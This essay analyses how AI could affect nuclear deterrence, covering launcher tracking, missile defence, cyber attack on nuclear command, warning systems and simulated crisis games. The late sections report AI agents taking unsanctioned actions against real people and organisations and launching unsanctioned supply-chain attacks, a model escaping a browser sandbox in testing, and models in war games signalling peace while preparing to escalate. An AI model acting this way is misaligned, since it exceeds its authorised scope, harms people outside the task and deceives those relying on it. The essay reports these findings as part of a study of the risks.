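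Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. But according to a research proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021), space radars have three modes, each with a different weakness. One detects only moving targets, so it loses a launcher that stops. Another covers only a small area at a time. The proposal argues that writers who overlook these limits have overestimated what the radars can do.

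AI can search the resulting pictures far faster than people can. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called this a proven use of AI and said the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can read. Some of the training material comes from parades in which China drove its launchers through Beijing.

Recognizing a launcher in a test picture is easier than finding one in a large country, though. Suppose satellites photograph 100 launchers and 100,000 other large vehicles. Software that recognizes 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles would report 99 launchers and 1,000 false targets, too many for an attacker to bomb. If better software wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other vehicles, it would report just ten false targets. That would be a very important improvement, but the software would still miss one launcher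 if it recognized the same share of them as before.

### How a smaller search area saves warheads

An attacker doesn't need to see a launcher at the moment of the strike. It can fire enough nuclear warheads to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone since someone last saw it. In open country this area is a circle, so

warheads needed ≈ (speed × delay ÷ R)²

where R is the distance within which one warhead destroys a launcher. If the launcher has to stay on a single road, the attacker needs only about (speed × delay ÷ R). The table uses an invented R of 4 kilometres and a speed of 30 kilometres an hour, and rounds up.

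| Delay since last sighting | Distance the launcher could drive | Warheads, open country | Warheads, one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 km | 57 | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | 15 | 4 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 2 | 2 |

Real launchers fall between the two columns, since they mostly use roads but can choose among several. Halving the delay cuts the open-country figure to about a quarter, and AI could contribute most to an attack by shortening that delay.

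AI cannot remove the whole delay between finding a missile and striking it. In 1988 an Air Force analysis found that better procedures could let crews retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes, according to Long and Green, and the service later fielded upgrades to speed up the process. Today's computers could presumably be faster. But a land-based missile still needs about half an hour to fly to Russia or China, so the figures for a 30-minute delay are close to the best AI can achieve with these missiles. Submarines that fire from nearby, or missiles that receive new targets in flight, could shorten the delay further. An attacker could also keep watching after launch and fire again if its satellites still worked.

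### The hunt for Soviet launchers

The United States has been working on this problem since 1985, when the Soviet Union fielded mobile intercontinental missiles. That July, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack them. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, the requirement was to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force, which shows that planners aimed to limit the damage from a Soviet strike rather than to disarm the Soviet Union completely.

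Much of the effort went into listening to the launcher crews' communications. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, and the crews have to talk to each other and to headquarters. Satellites that pick up the same signal from different positions can locate the transmitter, but probably only to within several kilometres. The content of the messages can be more useful. If a crew regularly reports that it is at "Location XYZ", and analysts work out over several years where that is, the next such report reveals the launcher's position.

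The United States also began work on a stealthy high-altitude drone to follow launchers from inside Soviet airspace, but cancelled it after the Cold War. Long and Green believe the listening programme had at least some success, but the agency's history has two blacked-out pages on the subject, and part of their evidence is a Russian officer quoting Western press reports. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

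They also object to drawing lessons from the failed hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Like Glaser and Fetter, they point to the Scud's smaller size and the use of conventional bombs. They add that American analysts had not studied the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, and that the Iraqis used landlines and couriers, which left little radio traffic to intercept.

These are fair objections, but the landlines should also worry an attacker, because another country could use them too. Long and Green reply that a nuclear state would be reluctant to do so, because orders would arrive slowly, the launchers would have to stay near connection points, and an attack on the network might leave crews with no instructions. A government can therefore use landlines to make its launchers harder to find, but it would lose some control over them.

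### How crews can hide

In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald modelled how cameras and radars in orbit might work together to follow mobile launchers. He found that earlier studies assumed, without saying so, that launcher crews would operate badly. If crews operate well, simple changes in routine can "easily" keep the launchers safe today, and technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. Some of those countermeasures are already in service.

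Lalwani described several of MacDonald's suggestions in the 80,000 Hours interview. Crews can cover stretches of road with netting so that a satellite cannot tell which launcher came out where. They can build decoys or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. They can also move in short bursts, at night or under cloud. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew with a timetable of their passes knows when to stop.

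In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if China used countermeasures. But he found that the missiles' survival was "not guaranteed", because the United States had so many warheads to spare. An attacker with that many warheads may be able to destroy even well-hidden missiles by bombing large areas.

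Russia has more room and better cover. The Russian International Affairs Council notes that forests hide Russia's launchers from satellites and weaken the effects of a nuclear explosion. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes a wide range of electronic systems that protect the launchers, including some that jam an enemy's sensors. These systems are in service, but nobody outside the Russian and American governments knows how well they would work against modern American satellites.

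Searchers can counter most of these tricks. More satellites shorten the gaps between visits, and radar can replace cameras in bad weather. Jamming hides what is inside an area but also reveals that someone may be hiding something there. An inflatable decoy launcher without the fuel tanker and radio traffic that accompany a real one will not fool analysts for long. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), concludes that advanced technology is giving the United States and others a growing ability to attack mobile nuclear forces.

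AI can help the side hiding its missiles too. It can plan routes around satellite passes and generate false radio messages for decoy convoys. An army can also corrupt the searcher's training data, for example by always putting a certain cover on its launchers in peacetime. If it removed the cover in a crisis, software that had learned to look for the cover would miss the launchers.

Good decoys force an attacker to use more warheads, even if they don't fool every sensor. If a country has 100 launchers and 300 convincing decoys, and each possible target takes six warheads to destroy, an attacker would need 2,400 warheads to destroy them all, more than the United States has deployed. If AI correctly identified two-thirds of the decoys, 200 targets would remain and 1,200 warheads would be enough. The defending country could respond by building more decoys, which cost far less than missiles.

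MacDonald shows what a competent army could do, but he doesn't claim that Russian and Chinese crews already do it. Good hiding takes constant practice, which an army may neglect in peacetime to save money. The United States now has to hide mobile launchers of its own. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) asks whether the new ones used by the US Army and Marine Corps could survive Chinese surveillance. They carry conventional missiles but have to hide from much the same sensors.

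Launchers are the part of the deterrent that AI threatens most directly. The necessary sensors exist, and better software for using them could plausibly help an attacker destroy many more launchers than before, particularly if the launchers were slow to leave their bases. But no public test comes close to showing that AI could find every launcher in a country that is trying to hide them.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

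Missile defence has to detect a launch, track the missile, pick out the warhead and hit it, all within about half an hour. The satellites and radars that warn of an attack already detect and track missiles fairly well. The hardest part is picking out the warhead, because missiles can release decoys with it. Space has no air to slow a light decoy down, so a balloon travels just as fast as a warhead.

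Software could help tell warheads from decoys by comparing how each object reflects radar and gives off heat. If ten missiles attacked, each carrying one warhead and 20 decoys, a defender that could not tell them apart and fired two interceptors at every object would need 420. The American system for stopping intercontinental missiles has 44, in Alaska and California. If software recognized 95 per cent of the warheads and rejected 90 per cent of the decoys, about 30 objects would remain, and the defender would need about 60 interceptors. If it rejected 95 per cent of the decoys, the defender would need 39.

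But if the attacker then doubled the number of decoys, the defender would need about 60 again. Winter-Levy notes that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, so the attacker can usually afford to keep going for longer. The defender also needs good data on enemy decoys to train its software, which the enemy has every reason to hide. The enemy could even release misleading decoys during test flights, knowing that American sensors were watching. Interceptors can also miss. If each has a 30 per cent chance of hitting, the figure that Glaser and Fetter used, two fired at the same target will both miss about half the time.

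One way to avoid decoys is to destroy the missile before it can release any, while its engines are still burning. This stage lasts only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be close by. For launches deep inside Russia or China, that means it has to be in orbit. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a programme, now called Golden Dome, that includes such interceptors. In May 2025 he put its cost at $175 billion.

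Orbiting interceptors keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. Imagine interceptors spread evenly in orbits 500 kilometres up, each able to fly at 4 kilometres a second for 120 seconds before the missile's engines stop. Each could reach a target within 480 kilometres. The share of the Earth that one interceptor covers is about

(480 ÷ (2 × 6,870))² ≈ 1 in 820

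where 6,870 kilometres is the distance from the centre of the Earth to the orbit. The defender therefore needs about 820 interceptors to have one in range, on average, of a given launch. To stop ten missiles fired together from the same region, it needs about 8,200, even if every shot hits. Choosing orbits that pass over the likely launch sites more often would lower these numbers somewhat.

AI could shorten the time between detecting a launch and firing an interceptor. If it saved 20 seconds, each interceptor could reach 560 kilometres and the number needed would fall from 820 to about 600. An enemy could offset this gain by building missiles with faster-burning engines. It could also fire more missiles at once, or shoot down some interceptors to open a gap.

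The United States has tried to build defences like this before. The Atlantic Council's *Missile Defense NATO Russia* lists several Cold War and later designs for hitting missiles early in flight, including Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed swarm of interceptors in space. None entered service. Sensors have had more consistent support. The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review backed a layer of satellites to track missiles for their whole flight and help separate warheads from decoys. *The Missile Defense Review* (2019), an article in the journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, called this the Pentagon review's most important recommendation.

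Winter-Levy said the United States could spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He pointed to work by Laura Grego, a physicist who studies missile defence, on how the contest between missiles and interceptors is likely to develop. He thought attackers keep large advantages, and calculations about decoys and orbits support that view.

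A limited defence looks more useful against the few missiles left after a first strike. If only three survived, even the present 44 interceptors would allow many shots at each. But the attacker has to know beforehand that both the strike and the defence will work. Its interceptors would face decoys they had never been used against, fired from launchers that its software had just failed to find.

Other weapons avoid the shield. Hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre on the way to their targets, and Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would approach a coastal city underwater. A state that lost confidence in its ballistic missiles could put more of its warheads on weapons like these. This would take time, but a national missile shield also takes years to build, and rivals can watch its construction.

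## Could AI-assisted cyber attack disable nuclear command?

A state that cannot find its enemy's missiles might still try to stop the order to fire them. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the area of greatest uncertainty. In 2026, AI models became much better at breaking into computers, but most of the important details of nuclear networks are secret.

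### Where the weak points are

Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in American nuclear command. These systems depend on outside suppliers, and an enemy who tampers with a part before delivery does not have to break in later. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites the pagers that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in 2024. The attackers had got into a commercial supply chain and hidden explosives in the devices, and malicious software could be planted the same way.

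Attackers could also get in through maintenance. Some military networks have an "air gap", meaning no connection to any other network, but engineers still have to bring in spare parts and new software. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that an air gap does not guarantee security. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz reportedly had one, but Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges there.

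Nobody can isolate a satellite completely, because it takes instructions by radio. Acton quotes three Russian experts, one of them a former general in the missile forces, who thought Russia's nuclear command was probably isolated enough to be safe from cyber attack. But they considered the radio links to satellites more vulnerable, especially those to satellites that warn of missile launches.

Entanglement with conventional forces leaves nuclear command more exposed to cyber attack, since a radar that serves both probably connects to conventional networks. Every nuclear state except Britain also has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and Acton sees these as a possible link between nuclear and conventional networks.

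Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that modernizing nuclear command with digital equipment makes it more efficient and reliable but also gives hackers more to attack. Fraise argues in *Hacker la bombe ?* that governments planning to keep nuclear weapons for decades are making an unstated bet that nobody will find a usable flaw in that time.

An attacker could also target the staff. Some of the 32 experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed worried that AI could identify people with nuclear duties from commercially sold phone data, then deceive or harass many of them at once with personalized messages. Security vetting screens for existing weaknesses, such as a secret that invites blackmail, but is much less effective against an enemy who sets out to create one. These are individual opinions, not an agreed finding.

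### What stands in the way

Launch orders travel by several routes. Suppose an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of blocking each of five routes, and success on one does not help with the others. The chance of blocking all five is

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17

A part that all five routes share would change the result. If the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of stopping everything through that part, the total becomes

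0.3 + (0.7 × 0.17) ≈ 0.42

States therefore run their systems on different frequencies and with different software, according to Winter-Levy. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls this kind of safeguard "containment", which means limiting how much of the force any one point can reach and avoiding a weakness common to all of it. Containment reduces efficiency. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that networks with a few central points work more efficiently, but that such points can give states a reason to escalate deliberately.

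Old equipment also makes an attack harder. Until 2019, one of the American systems for sending orders to missile crews used eight-inch floppy disks. An AI model trained largely on modern software would have little information about how such a machine works, though the owner may also struggle to find people who can repair it.

Testing may be an attacker's hardest problem. The attacker cannot try its software on the real network, because a failed attempt would reveal the flaw the software exploits and might look like the start of a war. It has to build a copy, whose accuracy depends on how much the attacker knows about a secret system. AI could speed up this work but could not supply the missing facts. The attacker would probably also need to stay inside the network until war began, perhaps for years, while the owner replaced equipment and searched for intruders.

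### Why a delay could matter

Acton thinks it is fanciful that a cyber "kill switch" could permanently shut down an enemy's nuclear command, because given enough time a state could find ways to use its weapons without the damaged electronics. Russia built Perimeter for a similar emergency. Acton thinks a cyber attack could at best be a "pause button" that would probably delay some forces longer than others.

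How much a pause in command helps an attacker depends on the victim's weapons. A country could lose its silo missiles in a twenty-minute pause if warheads were already on their way, but its submarines could still fire the next day. China's new silos and its apparent move towards launch on warning may therefore make it more sensitive to short interruptions. A longer pause would give an attacker time to hunt mobile launchers. It could also split the retaliation into smaller groups of missiles, which are easier to intercept, particularly from orbit, because new interceptors would move into range between launches.

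An attacker might also corrupt information without stopping it. Stuxnet fed Iranian operators false normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges. A similar attack on a warning system would hide a real strike from its operators. Against the American system, it would have to deceive both the satellites and the radars.

A government could also lose confidence in its command system even if nobody has attacked it. Acton points out that a state which doubts it could detect a sophisticated cyber attack might reasonably conclude that one is under way even when it sees no sign of one. No event would end this false alarm the way a false missile warning ends when no missiles arrive. Operators may add to the confusion, because those who would be blamed for a breakdown have a reason to suspect hackers.

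A worried government might remove the electronic locks from its weapons, for fear that hackers could jam them, or let more officers order a launch. Both steps protect against a broken command link but make unauthorized use easier. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on war games, supports this concern but finds a greater danger in overconfidence. Players who were too confident in their own cyber weapons tended to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Real leaders may act differently from players, but the finding suggests that an AI tool could do harm if its owner overestimates it, even if the tool would have failed.

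A successful attack might also endanger the attacker. Carol Ann Jones, who works on nuclear command policy at the Pentagon but was giving her own views, notes in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that a command system also keeps nuclear weapons safe and secure, even during a nuclear war. If an attack cut the links to some units after others had fired, the victim's leaders might be unable to tell the disconnected units to hold fire.

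### What the 2026 tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

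In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts alone are too few to show that the model had improved. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would still differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Better evidence comes from a second simulation, which involves industrial control equipment. The April version never finished it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

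AISI let the models start inside the network, and the simulations had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A little arithmetic shows how much defenders could matter. If they had just a 5 per cent chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps, a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to

0.6 × 0.95^32 ≈ 0.12

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a real attacker might need fewer steps or more. But a long attack gives even mediocre defenders many chances to stop it.

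In September OpenAI went further and classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, the model broke out of a web browser's protective "sandbox" and ran commands on the computer itself. In another, it started from an ordinary user's account and combined several flaws in the operating system to gain full control.

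An outside test had more mixed results. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to try Astra on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database, one in a common web browser and one in a mobile device. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52 per cent and the older model 51. Evasion matters a great deal against nuclear command because an intruder might have to stay hidden for years.

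These published results show that AI can now do much of the skilled work of a cyber attack once it has access to a system and can study the software. That changes the threat to any part of nuclear command that uses commercial databases or operating systems. But none of the results covers an isolated, guarded military network with secret equipment, and they do not show that an attacker could get into one or that the attack would work at the right moment.

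MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* quotes Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, as saying at an event in May that Mythos would "fundamentally" change warfare. Nick Polk, of the White House budget office, stressed there that an attacker first has to get into the network, a step AISI's simulations leave out. Their reported remarks did not mention nuclear command. No government is known to have said publicly that one of the new AI models could break into a nuclear command system, but a government that had found a vulnerability in its own system would have good reason not to disclose it.

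### Spying or preparing to attack?

Acton distinguishes cyber espionage, which copies data without damaging the system, from cyber attack, which corrupts data or makes it unavailable. A defender who finds foreign software in a network may need a long time to work out which purpose it serves. Even if the software can only spy, the enemy could use the flaw that let it in to install software that can attack, at least until engineers find and fix that flaw.

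Nuclear states have good reason to spy on each other's command systems. A government wants to know whether its rival is preparing to launch, and a hacker inside the rival's network could watch continuously, which even the best satellites cannot do. Even if the motive is purely defensive, the same information could help the spying government destroy the rival's mobile launchers. If the victim discovers the intrusion, it also learns that some of its defences have failed, whereas a crew hiding from satellites under camouflage netting never finds out whether the netting worked.

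The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators usually become more accurate with time, but in a crisis a president may have to decide before they have finished.

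A government trying to identify who was behind a cyber attack may also have to consider whether an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, acted without orders. In 2026 AISI reported that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during one of its own cyber tests. It later found in simulations that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither case involved nuclear systems. But if a government's agent strayed into a rival's military network, the government might not know, and the rival would find its denial hard to believe.

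### How one intrusion could go wrong

Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war in Europe. Russian hackers get into a ground network that handles data from American warning satellites, which also help missile defences protect air bases in Europe. The hackers only want to learn how well those defences can track Russian missiles, so they copy some files and change nothing.

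American technicians discover the intrusion but don't yet know what the software does, and analysts ask for several days to study it. That night an ageing part causes the feed from one satellite to fail for a few minutes. In peacetime the engineers would assume it was a fault, but now they can't rule out sabotage.

Officials have to judge whether Russia is trying to blind the United States before a nuclear strike. Say they had put the chance of a planned strike at 1 per cent. If Russia were planning one, it would very likely break into the warning network, say with a probability of 90 per cent. But it might well do so anyway to help its conventional forces, say with a probability of 30 per cent. The intrusion should then raise the estimate to

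(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.3) ≈ 0.03

A 3 per cent chance of nuclear war is alarming, but it is a reason to investigate and take precautions. If the officials forget the conventional motive and assume only a 1 per cent chance that Russia would break in when it was not planning a strike, the same calculation gives about 48 per cent. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only their estimate of how often a rival breaks into such networks for other reasons has changed.

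The president believes the higher figure, disperses the bombers and warns Moscow that the United States might answer an attack on its sensors with nuclear weapons. Russian leaders may not know what their hackers have done. They see bombers taking off and hear a nuclear threat, so they send mobile launchers out of their garrisons. American satellites photograph the launchers, which seems to confirm the original fear.

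Acton had described this mechanism in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) and called it "misinterpreted warning". It does not require the United States to fear losing its ability to retaliate. If American hackers had entered a Chinese network instead, China might also have feared losing its own ability to retaliate, which would have given it a stronger reason to act before its weapons or links were gone.

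The US president could wait for the analysts, because American radars would still show no missiles and American submarines would still be at sea. Waiting would be harder if the intruders had reached several systems at once. Acton's main remedy is for presidents to personally approve any cyber operation against another country's nuclear command, after hearing from people who understand how the other side might react.

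### Who finds the flaw first

AI can also help the defender, who starts with large advantages. A government can give an AI model its network plans and software code, let it attack an exact copy of the network every night, and repair the weaknesses it finds. An enemy has to guess at the network's design and code. The Pentagon is already using AI to help defend nuclear command against cyber attack, as Scharre and Depp reported.

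Who finds a flaw affects who else learns of it, and when. Military testers who find a flaw in their own system can fix it in secret. If a rival's intelligence service finds it, the victim may not learn of it until the attack. When an AI company finds a flaw in commercial software, it normally tells whoever maintains the software, as OpenAI and Irregular say they are doing with Astra's discoveries. A nuclear command that uses the same software might learn of the flaw at the same time as every other customer.

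Once the fix is public, attackers can compare the old version with the new one to work out what was wrong. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on that test. If AI lets attackers do this work quickly and for little money, slow repairs will become more dangerous.

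Governments do not publish how fast they patch nuclear command, but much of it is likely to be slower to patch than an office network. Engineers can sometimes write a fix in days, but they have to test it thoroughly because a faulty update could block a genuine launch order. They then have to carry it by hand to machines with no outside connection. A submarine might have to wait until the end of its patrol for the update. Engineers can often send new software to a satellite, but if the flaw is in the hardware, they may have to wait years for a replacement.

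In July 2026, AISI found that recent models anyone can download matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. A government with early access to the best models might therefore have roughly that long to find and repair the flaws those models can detect before weaker states and criminals catch up. AISI cautioned that its finding does not predict whether downloadable models will match the later jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A rival power could also have a secret model that is nearly as capable as the best models.

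Militaries can protect some information from hackers by keeping it off their networks. When an American missile submarine is on patrol, only the people aboard know where it is, so a hacker cannot steal its position from computers on shore. Acton suggests that armies that track their mobile launchers after dispersing them consider stopping. They would lose some control over the launchers, but an intruder could no longer find the launchers' locations in the network.

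## Does using AI inside nuclear command put the deterrent at risk?

A government can also weaken its nuclear command with software it installs itself. Since the Cold War, computers have processed warning data, routed messages and helped planners match weapons to targets, mostly by following fixed rules that engineers wrote. AI systems learn from data instead, and the newest include the language models behind chatbots. These systems can take on more of the work, but even their makers cannot fully explain why they give a particular answer.

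AI could make the decision to launch, or it could shape the information given to the person who decides. No public evidence shows that any state has handed the decision to AI, and most nuclear states have promised not to. Keeping AI out of the information is much harder. A president with ten minutes to decide sees only what other people and their software have selected, and an analyst who uses a language model to summarize intelligence may not think of the model as part of a nuclear system.

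### What the nuclear states are known to do

The United States has said the most about AI in nuclear command. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI should help nuclear commanders handle data but must never make their decisions. Scharre and Depp reported that the Pentagon has given AI in nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for intelligence analysis and conventional planning. Some of that intelligence analysis presumably reaches the people who advise the president in a nuclear crisis.

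Russia's Perimeter, a Cold War system for retaliating if the leadership is killed, is the best-documented case of automation in nuclear command, and its designers say officers still carry out the launch. The Poseidon torpedo must steer itself across an ocean, so it probably has a good deal of autonomy once someone has fired it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, worry that Russia could automate the launch itself, but they don't claim it has done so.

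China's 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and a country moving towards launch on warning has an obvious use for software that reads sensor data quickly. This gives China a motive to use AI in its warning system, but it does not show that China already does so.

North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that calls for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders, since the law does not describe a machine. Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Israel have published too little for outsiders to say how much AI their nuclear commands use.

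### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an AI warning system judges once an hour whether a nuclear attack is under way. It recognizes 99.9 per cent of real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours. Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century, which is 876,000 hours. Then

false alarms per century ≈ 876,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 88

chance that an alarm is real ≈ 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 88) ≈ 0.011

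The system gives the right answer in 99.99 per cent of hours, yet about 99 of every 100 alarms are false because real attacks are much rarer than the system's mistakes. Statisticians call an event's underlying frequency its base rate, and people who hear "99.99 per cent accurate" tend to overlook it.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, all of them invented:

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
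|---|---|
| One system, peacetime | 1 per cent |
| One system with a tenth as many false alarms, peacetime | 10 per cent |
| Two independent systems that must agree, peacetime | 99 per cent |
| Two systems that must agree, but 1 per cent of one system's false alarms also fool the other | 53 per cent |
| One system, in a crisis with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack each hour | 50 per cent |

Adding a second, independent sensor therefore helps far more than improving the first, which is why the Pentagon wants both a satellite and a radar to report the same attack. AI could unintentionally undermine this rule. If one program interprets the data from both sensors, or if two programs learned from the same simulations, a single flaw can make both sensors appear to confirm an attack that isn't happening.

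The crisis figure is the most worrying. The machine is as accurate as before, but an officer who has rightly dismissed every alarm for years can no longer safely dismiss the next one. The officer also cannot know whether the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 an hour or 1 in a million, and at 1 in a million an alarm would again be almost certainly false.

### How AI could mislead the people in charge

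As with sonar, a less sensitive warning system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real attacks. Engineers would struggle to find the right balance because no country has recorded a nuclear missile attack. They have to train and test the software on substitutes such as simulations, test launches and conventional missile attacks. An enemy planning a first strike would have good reason to make it look different from these, so nobody could measure the 99.9 per cent in the example.

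People can also trust a machine too much, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In the British case, the computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had about a minute to question that. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, did not trust his computer's warning in September 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false reading.

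Petrov's judgement was useful because he reasoned about something outside the computer's analysis. If an officer rejects 90 per cent of the 88 false alarms in the example, about nine get through in a century. If the officer comes to trust the machine after years of good performance and rejects only half, 44 get through. A very reliable machine can weaken the human check on it, and an AI that gives fluent reasons for its conclusion may do so faster than a flashing light.

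An enemy could exploit this trust with faked data. One who understood the software might design signals to cause a false alarm or suppress a real one, sometimes without breaking into a network. Suppose someone posts a forged video of missile launchers leaving their base, and 39 websites copy it. A language model that summarizes the news could report 40 signs of an attack, when all 40 come from the same forged video. Human analysts make the same error, but they usually take longer and can telephone someone to check.

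AI can also leave a leader with less time, even though speed is its main attraction. If a program recommends a response within seconds, advisers may feel they have to answer nearly as fast. Advisers who insist on understanding the recommendation first may spend longer examining it than they would have spent reading the sensor data. A rival that believes the other side now decides faster may also speed up its own procedures.

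### How AI could give leaders more time

American leaders would have roughly 11 to 27 minutes to decide after satellites detected an intercontinental attack. If software compared the sensor readings in seconds and saved the staff three minutes, leaders would have 27 per cent more time in the shorter case and 11 per cent more in the longer one, which is enough to wait for a reading from another radar.

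Software could also identify many false alarms. Almost all the conferences that American warning officers held around 1980 to evaluate possible attacks ended without further action. A program trained on decades of data on sunlight, forest fires, space launches and faulty equipment might recognize the cause of such an alarm before a conference began.

AI could help most before any launch, by comparing an enemy's present activity with thousands of ordinary days so that officials can tell an exercise from preparations for war. The KGB officers who watched London ministries for lights left on late had no such comparison, and good data might have shown Moscow that the lights were often on late. But the KGB also had a computer model, which produced an alarming number because its designers had built it to measure the wrong thing.

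AI might also find a working route for a launch order after an attack destroys part of the network. A president who expected the order to get through would be under less pressure to launch on warning.

These advantages are real, and a government that refused all AI in warning would keep the faults of its present system. The benefits are clearest when the software helps people check or dismiss an alarm and its mistakes would not be fatal. If the software wrongly dismisses a real attack, the United States can still retaliate from submarines at sea. That mistake is more dangerous for a state that keeps most of its weapons in silos, so such a state may prefer a more sensitive system and accept more false alarms.

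### What language models chose in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that suffered the accident received this information.

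The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and sometimes signalled peace while preparing to escalate. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. When threatened, the models escalated more often than they complied. They rarely launched full strategic nuclear attacks, but Payne concluded that the taboo against nuclear use did not restrain them.

Deadlines strongly affected the results. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. When the two played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If they were evenly matched with or without a deadline, a complete reversal like this would happen by chance about once in 32 times, which is suggestive, but the sample is small.

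Payne's games show that a model can look cautious in one test and aggressive in another, which is a problem for anyone trying to certify a model as safe. They are much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would end. Every game had a winner, so escalating could help a model win, and nothing it did could kill anyone. All the players were models, so the games include no human leaders to compare them with. And no government has proposed giving a chatbot the president's role.

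Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested AI models in the more realistic role of adviser. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI, wrote 151 multiple-choice scenarios. In the 76 about escalation, a model had to recommend that a nuclear-armed state do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The rest dealt with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They gave each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times, with the options in random order, for a total of 380,560 responses.

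In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

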